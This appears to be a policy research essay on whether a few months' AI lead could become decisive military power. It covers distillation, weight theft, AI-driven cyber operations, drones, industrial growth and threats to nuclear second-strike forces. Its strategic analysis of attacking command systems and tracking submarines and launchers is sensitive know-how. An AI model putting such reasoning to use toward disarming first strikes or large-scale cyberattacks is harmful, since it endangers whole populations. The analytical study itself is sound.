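SCSP, an American think tank on technology competition, reports in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that Fable 5 scores 163 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Kimi K3 scores 158. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points would be about four months of progress. The pace may have increased since. In Epoch AI's data, the four-month gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026 was equivalent to eight points, and at that rate five points would be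 only two and a half months.

Models can also look close because a test measures something other than the relevant ability. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports ratings from the Arena leaderboard, where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points and Alibaba's had 1,449. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's model about 58% of the time. But votes on everyday questions are weak evidence of how well a model could do AI research.

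Followers have usually matched a released model within about three to eight months. On the same index, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers made advances of their own, and that benchmark scores cannot separate these from the effects of copying.

### What followers can copy

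The best-documented form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of using about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to collect at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. SCSP stresses that nobody has independently verified these figures. Distillation can begin quickly. MiniMax, one of the four companies, reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of that model's release.

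Epoch AI thinks distillation may let a developer reach similar capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Distillation works better for some abilities than others. For example, a smaller model trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1 scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%, but 62% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72%. A developer probably also needs to give its model a lot of trial-and-error practice, which requires its own training tasks and compute.

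Developers can also hire people who know how a rival's systems work. So far, such hiring has probably helped the leaders at least as much as the followers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and says most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions tend to stay there.

Open-weight models help both sides too. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. If other states kept publishing after an exit, the departing state could continue learning from them while keeping its own work secret.

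Followers still have to do much of the research themselves. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI use far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, despite all the information available to them. A published paper or a competitor's product may show that an idea works without showing how to make it work.

Stealing a model's weights would avoid most of this effort. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary gigabit connection could send in a little over two hours. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, and warns that China could get superhuman AI right after those companies build it.

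### Would copying continue during a secret sprint?

A departing state could stop most of this quickly. On the first day, it could ban its companies from publishing research or releasing model weights, and bar key researchers from working abroad. It could also let only its own researchers use new models, which would make those models very hard to distil. Anthropic set a partial precedent in April 2026, when it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Rivals could still use answers they had collected from older models, but these would mostly help them reach the pre-exit frontier.

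Some knowledge would probably still leak. Epoch AI describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which other developers put more effort into an idea once they learn that someone has made it work. Even a secret project could have this effect if its results became visible, for instance through an unusually capable cyberattack. Spies would also have a stronger reason to steal the weights.

The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States might end up with a larger lead if it slowed AI development while improving security. A state that began a sprint with poorly protected data centres could lose much of its advantage to theft. But a long treaty might give its companies time to secure them before it left.

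Anthropic estimates that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both distillation and China's access to restricted American chips. If the lead is now four to eight months, these measures would add four to 20 months. Anthropic has a stake in the issue, and its estimate does not separate the effect of preventing distillation from the effect of restricting chips. tilmanr and Schaeffer also think that distillation may matter a great deal and that the United States could do much to prevent it.

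In Gan's main example, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and ending diffusion would lengthen it to about 20. So the leading state could also use secrecy if a trailing state left the treaty. It could immediately deny the departing state access to its models, long before a chip embargo had much effect.

### Catching up with a leader that keeps moving

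All these catch-up times assume that the leader has halted. This makes sense if a trailing state leaves while the leading state still obeys the treaty. But if the leading state leaves, it will keep advancing while the others try to catch up.

In the simple version of Gan's model, if the leader advances at a steady speed *v*, the gap moves towards (v − a) / d. A follower whose own research is slower than the leader's never catches up, but copying stops it from falling ever further behind. With the values from the earlier example, the lag would settle below about seven and a half months no matter how fast the leader moved. Without copying, the lag would keep growing for as long as the leader was faster.

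The full model shows how much this could matter in a sprint. Suppose the leading state leaves the treaty at 0 on the model's scale, with AI that automates machine learning engineering, and its rivals are six months behind. After 18 months it reaches 1, with AI that surpasses human scientists. The table, calculated from Gan's equations, shows where different followers would be by then. The third row assumes the United States leaves with three quarters of the world's compute and every other state joins a single project.

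| Follower | Starts at once | Starts three months late |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's main example, copying continues | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| The same follower, copying stops | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| All other states together, with a third of the leaver's compute, copying stops | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Compute equal to the leaver's, copying stops | 0.61 | 0.47 |

None of these followers catches up before the leaver finishes. A three-month delay makes little difference to a follower that relies on copying, because it has more to copy when it starts. The delay sets a follower back much more if it has as much compute as the leaver and must do its own research. A government in that position would gain a lot by planning its response in advance.

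The results for the other states could be too pessimistic, because the calculation keeps their share of compute fixed. Over 18 months, a successful chip embargo could give them more compute than the United States. They might also steal a model partway through and skip much of the research. But they would have fewer chips to run it on, so the United States could still use many more copies.

The third row is also optimistic in assuming that rival governments and companies could combine their chips and researchers immediately. A single country could also pool its chips. The AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* describes a scenario, now out of date, in which a Chinese national project has at least ten times as much compute as DeepSeek alone. Under the square-root rule, its research would go about three times as fast as DeepSeek's. But the departing state could pool its own chips before announcing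 its exit.

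## How quickly could better AI become military power?

A state that finished a sprint months ahead of its rivals would have better software than anyone else and the chips to run it, but not yet better weapons or a larger economy. To gain a decisive strategic advantage, it would have to turn that software into something its armed forces could use before its rivals built similar AI.

### The case for a rapid change

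The best-known case that better AI could quickly become military power is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers and to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could make a war as one-sided as the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in 100 hours of ground fighting. Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks, compared with the coalition's 31. If AI improved extremely fast, Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough for such a victory, because the first superintelligent systems could shut down enemy forces by hacking, direct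 small swarms of drones against enemy leaders or help develop biological weapons.

The Gulf War is good evidence of what better weapons can do once an army has them, but weaker evidence of how quickly an army can get them. The coalition used equipment that factories had already built and crews already knew how to operate, and it still spent more than five months moving its forces into place before it started bombing. The F-117 stealth aircraft, one of its most advanced weapons, took almost five years to go from a development contract in 1978 to service in 1983.

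Faster research could shorten the design stage. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. At that tenfold pace, a state would need two to three years to get 20 to 30 years ahead, which fits Aschenbrenner's main claim. Getting that far ahead in six months would require research 40 to 60 times as fast as usual, and the state would still have to build and test its designs.

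The table lists the main routes from better AI to military power, starting with those that need the least new equipment. The times are rough judgements that assume AI is somewhat better than the best human experts. Superintelligence might shorten all of them.

| Route | New equipment | Steps from a capable model to a military effect | Slowest step | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | Almost none | Choose targets, get in, disrupt them, use the disruption before they recover | Getting into well-defended military systems | Weeks to months |
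| Intelligence and planning | Almost none | Connect the model to secret data, check its conclusions, change plans | Persuading commanders to rely on it | Weeks to months |
| New weapons | Prototypes, test sites, production lines | Design, build, test, manufacture, train crews | Testing and manufacture | Years |
| Autonomous forces | Thousands to millions of drones or other machines | Write and test the control software, install it, build more machines, reorganise units | Mass production | Months with existing machines, a year or more for a new fleet |
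| Industry run by robots | Robots, factories, power plants | Build robots, use them to build factories, expand, switch to making arms | Growing from very few robots | Several years |

### Cyber operations

The best evidence concerns hacking, because researchers have tested it directly. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Its report *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to do this, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A newer version succeeded in six of ten, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

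By December, the AI Security Institute had built a better-protected network called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, but a government using AI for war would presumably do the same.

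Tests on real software and hardware show smaller gains. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Claude Mythos Preview is the closest thing to a measured case of what a lead of several months would be worth. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of how well the model could exploit known software flaws, and found that it was around seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. That jump is about as large as the American lead over China.

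The practical gain in finding unknown flaws was less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one more flaw, a minor one, and raised four false alarms.

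Early users of Mythos-like models still had to direct them and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to companies that wanted to protect their software, so its release is better evidence about defence than about attack.

Evidence from real attacks is mixed. In September 2026 software companies were releasing fixes at record rates, but nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Two months later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and their tools included cheap open models. Criminals' use of AI is weak evidence of what a government could do with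 a much better secret model, but it suggests that AI first makes badly protected targets easier to attack.

Military networks are harder to disrupt. Many have no connection to the internet, and armed forces can watch for intruders and switch to other equipment. An attacker also has to take advantage of the disruption before it ends. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's armed forces used. The Ukrainians found other ways to communicate, and the Russian army failed to take Kyiv.

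A superintelligent hacker might disable far more systems at once. But a military leader planning to rely on such an attack could not rehearse it on the real target, and would have to trust a simulation built from incomplete information.

### Intelligence and planning

A capable model could also help a state understand its enemy and use its existing forces better. Pruet and colleagues suggest that a state might use one to infer what leaders had said in private from their behavior, without spying on them, or to rediscover a secret technique from basic principles. For example, outside researchers independently invented public-key cryptography, a way of sending coded messages without first sharing a secret key, after British intelligence had kept it secret for years.

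An AI that could plan only slightly further ahead than its rival might suddenly start winning some contests that it would previously have lost. Pruet and colleagues consider a military move that looks attractive for several steps and then turns out to be a trap. A planner who can look far enough ahead can set the trap, and an opponent who can't will walk into it. Supplying an army involves many decisions like this.

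There are limits to how well better AI could predict an enemy's plans or the course of a war. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that a general can choose between plans of attack by flipping a coin in private. No AI, however capable, could work out the choice before the order went out. Wars also depend on many interactions that nobody can observe in enough detail to predict.

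The slowest step is probably persuading people to rely on the AI. Commanders would need evidence that its advice was better than their own, and they couldn't test it in a real war beforehand. Even excellent advice would leave them with the same ships, aircraft and ammunition.

### New weapons and autonomous forces

AI can design a weapon without a factory, but engineers have to build a prototype, find out where the design fails and try again. Better simulations would reduce the number of tests, and robots could run more of them at once. Some tests would still take months, such as tests of how materials age or how crews perform in bad weather.

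Manufacturing takes time even in an emergency. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in the spring of 1941. The factory completed its first bomber in the autumn of 1942 and reached about one an hour in 1944. AI could plan manufacturing better than Ford's managers did, but construction crews and machine tools would still limit how fast production could start.

Drones are relatively easy to make. By 2024, less than three years after the Russian invasion, Ukraine was producing about two million a year. A state could also improve its existing drones by installing better software, which might take only weeks for simple models. This would help most if it already had many drones when its AI was ready. Chinese companies make most of the world's small commercial drones, so the United States might have better software but far fewer drones to install it on.

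If a treaty limited only AI training, a state could build drones before leaving it. After leaving, the state would need to develop only the software. Rivals could see the stockpile growing, though, and might build their own drones or start working on defences.

### Why armed forces change slowly

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well a country's armed forces absorb it. He compared an unprepared military to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

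Fearon explains why turning better AI into military power takes time. Suppose AI discovered how to make drone swarms work extremely well. People would still have to set up factories and make a thousand small decisions about production, and the armed forces would have to make thousands more about how to use the swarms. The people involved would have different goals and different information.

History offers some evidence that military power depends on how forces organise their technology, as well as how much of it they have. In 1940 France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but the German army had organised its tanks, radios and aircraft to work together, and it won in six weeks. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, has argued that military innovations spread more slowly when they cost more and require more reorganisation. Jeffrey Ding, another political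 scientist, argues that countries gained most from technologies like electricity by spreading them and the skills to use them widely, which took decades.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI, which they call a "normal technology", to follow a similar path. Pruet and colleagues quote their warning that AI could even slow science, if accurate predictions let researchers use flawed theories for longer.

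These arguments are strongest for changes that involve a lot of people and equipment. They are much weaker for cyberattacks, which a small team could carry out without reorganising an army. Slow adoption by defenders can even help the attacker. Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre, whom Martin quotes, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders, who have to keep their systems working while they protect them.

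Better AI might also handle much of its own adoption by writing training manuals, adapting old equipment and coordinating thousands of suppliers. A government in a hurry could save time by letting it make many of the decisions involved without waiting for approval, but that would give a barely tested system control over weapons.

### An industrial base run by robots

A country could also use AI to grow its economy enough to make more of every kind of weapon. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast this could happen if AI can do people's work at a competitive cost. Robots would remove the shortage of workers that normally limits growth. If a $30,000 robot worked 24 hours a day and replaced labour costing $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks.

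Binder used American data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. With construction delays, doubling would take longer, but less than two years. The estimate assumes no new technology, so better production methods could make growth faster.

But today's economy has few robots and few of the machines needed to build more. Binder expects total production to take several years to double after suitable AI arrives. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. These delays are much longer than the lead a state would gain by leaving a treaty first. Binder considers a few years unimportant because nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, which is reasonable for a long-range forecast.

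The country that leads in AI might not benefit most from it. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could achieve industrial dominance even if another country builds human-level AI first. In the first stage they describe, AI directs human workers, which would favour a country with many factories. China's manufacturing output is nearly twice that of the United States.

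### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In the growth example from *Introducing Plan A*, where the American economy grows 150% a year and China's grows 100%, the American economy takes ten years to become nine times the size of China's, because the ratio between them rises by a factor of only 2.5 / 2 = 1.25 each year. After one year the American economy is 25% larger, and China could match American military spending by raising its own from 4% of its economy to 5%. If China then got equally good AI and grew at the same rate, the American economy would stay 25% larger.

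Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) presents a stronger version, in which growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger because more output pays for more AI and robots. If Y is a country's output and k is a constant, then

growth rate of Y = k × Y

A larger economy then grows faster than a smaller one, so an initial advantage keeps increasing. The table compares this case with the Plan A example and with two economies that both double every year, one of which starts six months earlier. In the last column, the leader begins with 60% of world output and takes a year to double for the first time.

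| Months after the leader starts | 150% growth against 100% | Both double yearly, one starts six months early | Growth speeds up with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| 21 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 5.0 |

The last column shows the leader's output as a multiple of everyone else's, and the other two show it as a multiple of a single rival's. Even when growth speeds up with size, the ratio changes little in the first six months. The leader's advantage grows large only near the end of the second year, when its economy is doubling every few months. All three columns start from an automated economy that already exists, so they exclude the years needed to build it.

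Forethought also thinks a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, because smaller economies could trade with one another and grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter. A rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would bring its share to about 70%, but Britain's took generations.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. The best AI would be most valuable when combined with workers and factories around the world, so American companies would want to sell its services abroad. German factories, for example, might then make the new robots, and Germany would learn how they worked. The United States could prevent this only by blocking profitable sales, which Forethought thinks would take a large, coordinated effort. A state that had just left a treaty to sprint might be more willing than most to make that effort, but it would lose access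 to foreign factories.

A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrecy would be easier once AI systems did all the research, because no human would know enough to leak the important discoveries. The commenter believes even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world with a large enough head start ("Years definitely, months maybe"), as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

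So a lead of a few months cannot become decisive through ordinary growth. The leader would have to use something faster, most likely cyber operations, or make its lead permanent by stopping its rivals from building the same AI.

### Weak states and major powers

A few months' lead could matter a great deal against a weak state. Many governments have poorly protected networks, few cyber specialists and no frontier AI of their own. A country with a much stronger army could use better AI to disrupt such a government's communications, find its leaders and win before anyone else intervened. But this would bring the United States or China little closer to a decisive strategic advantage, because both could already defeat most small states without AI.

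A major power would be much harder to overcome because it has many separate military networks, its own AI and the industry to replace what it loses. It could also use slightly older AI to find and repair flaws before the leader attacked, much as curl's maintainers did before they tried Mythos Preview. Open models would help it keep up. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries no longer think anyone can confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

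The leader would therefore need to disable a large part of its rival's forces almost at once, keep them disabled, and prevent the rival from finishing its own sprint. Even then, the rival might still have nuclear weapons. Fearon argues that even a huge economic and technological advantage would not make it safe to invade a country that could destroy some of the attacker's cities.

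## Would nuclear deterrence still hold?

Before 1945, an attacker usually had to defeat a country's armed forces before destroying its cities. With nuclear missiles, a state can devastate its enemy even while losing a war. Whether a lead in AI could be decisive therefore depends heavily on the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will accept a very high risk. For example, the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power but have rarely been able to make it do anything it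 strongly opposes.

That comparison comes from Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 with Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they explain that an attacker could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, stop the order to launch them, or shoot down the missiles. To destroy the weapons, the attacker would have to hit missile silos, whose locations are usually known, and also find and hit submarines and mobile launchers.

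The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that nuclear arsenals were becoming easier to destroy even without advanced AI. States have traditionally protected their weapons by hardening them against blasts or hiding them. They say more accurate missiles and better sensors have weakened both methods.

The table sets out what an attacker would have to do. The rough times again assume AI somewhat better than the best human experts.

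| Task | Physical obstacle | What the attacker would need | Likely countermeasure | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Radar can't see through seawater, and modern submarines are very quiet | Thousands of underwater drones or sensors | Guarded waters, decoys, jamming | A decade or more |
| Track mobile launchers | They move often and hide in tunnels or under nets | Dozens of radar satellites | Decoys, faster vehicles, attacks on satellites | Months with existing satellites, years with new ones |
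| Disrupt command systems | Networks are separate, secret and partly offline | Mostly software, plus weapons to follow up the attack | Backup channels, standing orders to retaliate | Months, but with no realistic test |
| Stop missiles in flight | They are fast and numerous, and decoys travel with them | Thousands of interceptors or more | More missiles, more decoys, other ways to deliver a bomb | A decade or more |

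### Finding submarines

American ballistic missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. Searchers mostly have to listen for them, and the submarines often make little noise. In 2009, for example, a British and a French nuclear submarine collided in the Atlantic.

AI could combine faint signals from many sensors to find submarines, but more sensitive software also raises more false alarms. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites theoretical work showing that too many false alarms can make a tracking system fail even with unlimited computing power. The threshold depends on the sensors, so AI could help by inventing better ones, but at some point better analysis of the same data would no longer help.

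Even perfect sensors would need time, because a submarine can move into an area that the searchers have just left. In Stefanick's simplest model, the searchers never raise a false alarm and always detect a submarine within a fixed distance. If they need a time T to sweep the whole area once, the chance that they have found a given submarine after time t is

1 − e^(−t/T)

Searchers would need three times as long as one sweep to have a 95% chance of finding a given submarine, and 4.6 times as long to have a 99% chance. If there were ten submarines, they would need almost seven times as long as one sweep to have a 99% chance of finding them all. They would also have to keep following each submarine they found until they had found the last.

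Searching 30 million square kilometres a day would take almost 10,000 underwater drones like Australia's Ghost Shark, if each could hear a submarine five kilometres away on either side. The Ghost Shark travels at 13 km an hour and has a range of 1,600 km, according to Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*. At that speed, each drone would search about 3,000 square kilometres a day. It would reach the end of its range after five days, before the week-long search for ten submarines was over.

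Better sensors could make this much easier. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, researchers would have made as much progress as they would have in a century at the old rate, and the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. One possibility is a magnetic sensor made from a material that superconducts at higher temperatures, which would be easier to use at sea. AI has shown promise in the search for such materials, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

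At that tenfold pace, six months of research would achieve what would otherwise take five years. The leader could learn how to build a much better sensor in that time, but would still have to manufacture thousands of them and put them in the right places, which rivals would probably notice.

China is planning a sensor network called "Transparent Ocean", which would stretch from the seabed to satellites and use AI to combine the data. Asia Times reports that some Chinese articles say the network could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%, and quotes a prediction that AI could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s. Horowitz says the network is still at the research and prototype stage, and doubts that AI will make the ocean transparent because communicating underwater is so difficult.

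Specialists who have studied the physics are more sceptical. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, concludes that of the technologies usually discussed, only AI analysis of sonar recordings improves detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to ballistic missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades, and Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Warmer seas may also help them hide. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that climate change is reducing the range at which submarines can be heard in most of the areas it covers. But if AI did most of the research, progress that would ordinarily take decades could happen much faster.

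Submarines have lost their concealment before. During the Cold War, American submarines often followed Soviet ones from port. An American admiral later recalled that the navy could "do a body count and know exactly where they were". Soviet submarines were noisy then, and many had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean.

China's submarines have a similar problem with geography, and they are probably still noisier than American ones. Stefanick thinks that China and Russia can compensate by keeping their submarines in guarded waters near home, where aircraft, mines and seabed sensors threaten any hunter. A submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead its pursuer past friendly sensors, a tactic CIA analysts called "delousing". AI-improved sensors could therefore protect submarines as well as find them.

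### Tracking mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which are more vulnerable than submarines to a short AI lead. Satellites already collect more images than human analysts can examine, and AI could examine the rest. A state could install better software without building anything visible, so its rivals might not know that their launchers had become easier to find.

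To destroy a mobile launcher, the attacker would have to know where it was when the warhead arrived. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and China. In that time, a truck driving at 40 km an hour could move up to 20 km in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that a missile fired from a nearby submarine on a low path could arrive in ten minutes. That would reduce the area to about 140 square kilometres. Roads and terrain would narrow it further, and satellites that watched continuously could let the attacker update the target.

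*Hide and Seek*, an MIT thesis, estimates that continuous tracking would take at least 50 radar satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. It finds that many countermeasures are cheap or already available. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) similarly doubted that a proposed American satellite system could follow China's launchers continuously, but warned that a large enough nuclear attack might destroy the launchers anyway.

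A defender without equally good AI can still build decoys, hang nets over roads or drive its launchers faster. In a crisis it could attack the satellites. The attacker's AI might learn to recognise a particular decoy, but the attacker could not be sure that it had seen every type.

### Disrupting the order to retaliate

Cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would need the least new equipment. Winter-Levy considers them the most plausible way for AI to threaten these systems, but also the hardest to assess because governments keep the details secret. An attack might blind the satellites and radars that warn of incoming missiles, or stop orders from reaching nuclear forces.

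The American nuclear command-and-control system alone has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and command posts. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit. Rehearsing an attack on the real networks would be especially risky, because the victim might mistake the rehearsal for the start of a war.

Disabling the networks would probably only delay retaliation. The attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the other side restored contact with them, and some forces could retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead.

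Fearon recommends disconnecting nuclear systems more thoroughly from other networks and using printed tables of random codes. Both are old techniques that a government could introduce quickly. But disconnection can't protect against weaknesses such as a fault built into the equipment or an officer whom the attacker has deceived.

### Missile defence

Missile defences would give the attacker some room for error, but they would have less than half an hour to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys and hit targets moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says a proposed American system could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

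Pimpale thinks AI could change the economics of missile defence. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so an attacker can cheaply build more missiles than the defences can handle. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage. Pimpale expects AI to make military equipment about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, because much of the cost of aerospace products comes from office work and engineering.

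However, the example is more favourable than the forecast. A tenfold saving would reduce the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, and even that may be hard to achieve. At two rocket companies that Pimpale examines, research and administration make up roughly half to 70% of costs, so eliminating them completely would make the products only two to three times cheaper. A tenfold saving would also require much cheaper manufacturing, parts and testing.

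The attacker would also need time to deploy its defenses. Pimpale envisages tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and SpaceX took more than six years to launch its first 10,000 Starlink satellites. The rival's missiles and decoys would become cheaper too if it built equally good AI a few months after the leader. A cost advantage would therefore matter most if the leader could keep its lead for years.

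A state could also deliver a bomb without a ballistic missile. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that is supposed to travel thousands of kilometres. Fearon suggests that a state facing near-perfect missile defences might smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's country. Smuggling them in would be extremely dangerous for everyone, but it would make the defences much less reassuring.

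### How reliable would the attack have to be?

Suppose 200 warheads survive a first strike, and the attacker has the same chance, p, of stopping each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that none lands is p^200. If p is 99%, that chance is only about 13%, and on average two warheads get through. If p is 99.9%, it is about 82%.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | None of 50 lands | None of 200 lands | None of 1,500 lands |
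|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 99% | 61% | 13% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% | 22% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 98% | 86% |

The first column is about the size of North Korea's arsenal. In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) expected China to have about 700 deliverable warheads within a few years and cited a Pentagon projection of at least 1,500 by 2035. A first strike that destroyed 87% of 1,500 warheads would leave about 200. Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry that many, though China's carry fewer.

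Real failures would not be independent. If every interceptor used the same software, one unfamiliar decoy could fool all of them. If the interceptors always succeeded or failed together, an attacker with 99% reliability would have a 99% chance of stopping all 200 warheads and a 1% chance of stopping none, in which case its country would be destroyed. An average of two warheads would still land, but the attacker would usually stop them all, whereas with independent failures at least one would usually get through.

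A weakness shared by all the surviving weapons could also undermine retaliation. For example, if they all depended on one communications network, a single cyberattack could stop them all. Using several unrelated ways to send orders and deliver warheads makes that much less likely.

The attacker also wouldn't know how reliable its system was. Suppose its advisers think the system is equally likely to stop 99.9% or 90% of warheads. The chance that none of the 200 lands is then about 41%. Testing individual interceptors would help, but nobody can rehearse the whole attack against an enemy trying to survive.

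Some strategists would accept a strike that left the enemy with some nuclear weapons. American policy has long included "damage limitation", which means destroying as many enemy weapons as possible so that fewer reach American cities. A leader who was already convinced that nuclear war was coming might attack in the hope of losing two cities instead of 20. In peacetime, though, even a small chance of losing one city would be a strong reason not to attack.

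### Could superintelligence find another way?

These obstacles might not apply to AI far beyond human ability. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state with sole control of superintelligence might develop "superweapons" and dominate its rivals. Such a state might discover a sensor or weapon that nobody has imagined. Experts have failed to foresee important technologies before, so our inability to describe such a discovery today is only weak evidence against it.

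Fearon replies that the argument has no natural stopping point. If a government disconnects its nuclear systems, someone can suppose that the AI manipulates the operators instead, or even the country's leaders. Fearon accepts that there might be no defence against highly effective mind control, but sees little use in planning for an AI with unlimited powers.

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that even a superintelligent computer may be unable to combine the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike. Such claims deserve caution, since by late 2026 AI had already overturned one widely used assumption about hard computing problems. Missing information is a firmer obstacle. If no sensor has picked up any trace of a submarine, there may be too little evidence for any AI to locate it.

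A superweapon would make a six-month lead decisive only if the leader could invent it, build enough of it and trust it without a full test before the rival could respond. The weapon would also have to disarm the rival. A new biological weapon, for example, could kill millions of people and still leave submarine crews at sea able to retaliate.

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than rivals can protect their weapons. A very fast takeoff could briefly leave rivals' second-strike forces vulnerable. The leader would have to recognise this in time and persuade its own government to gamble on it. The United States never took such a gamble during its nuclear monopoly.

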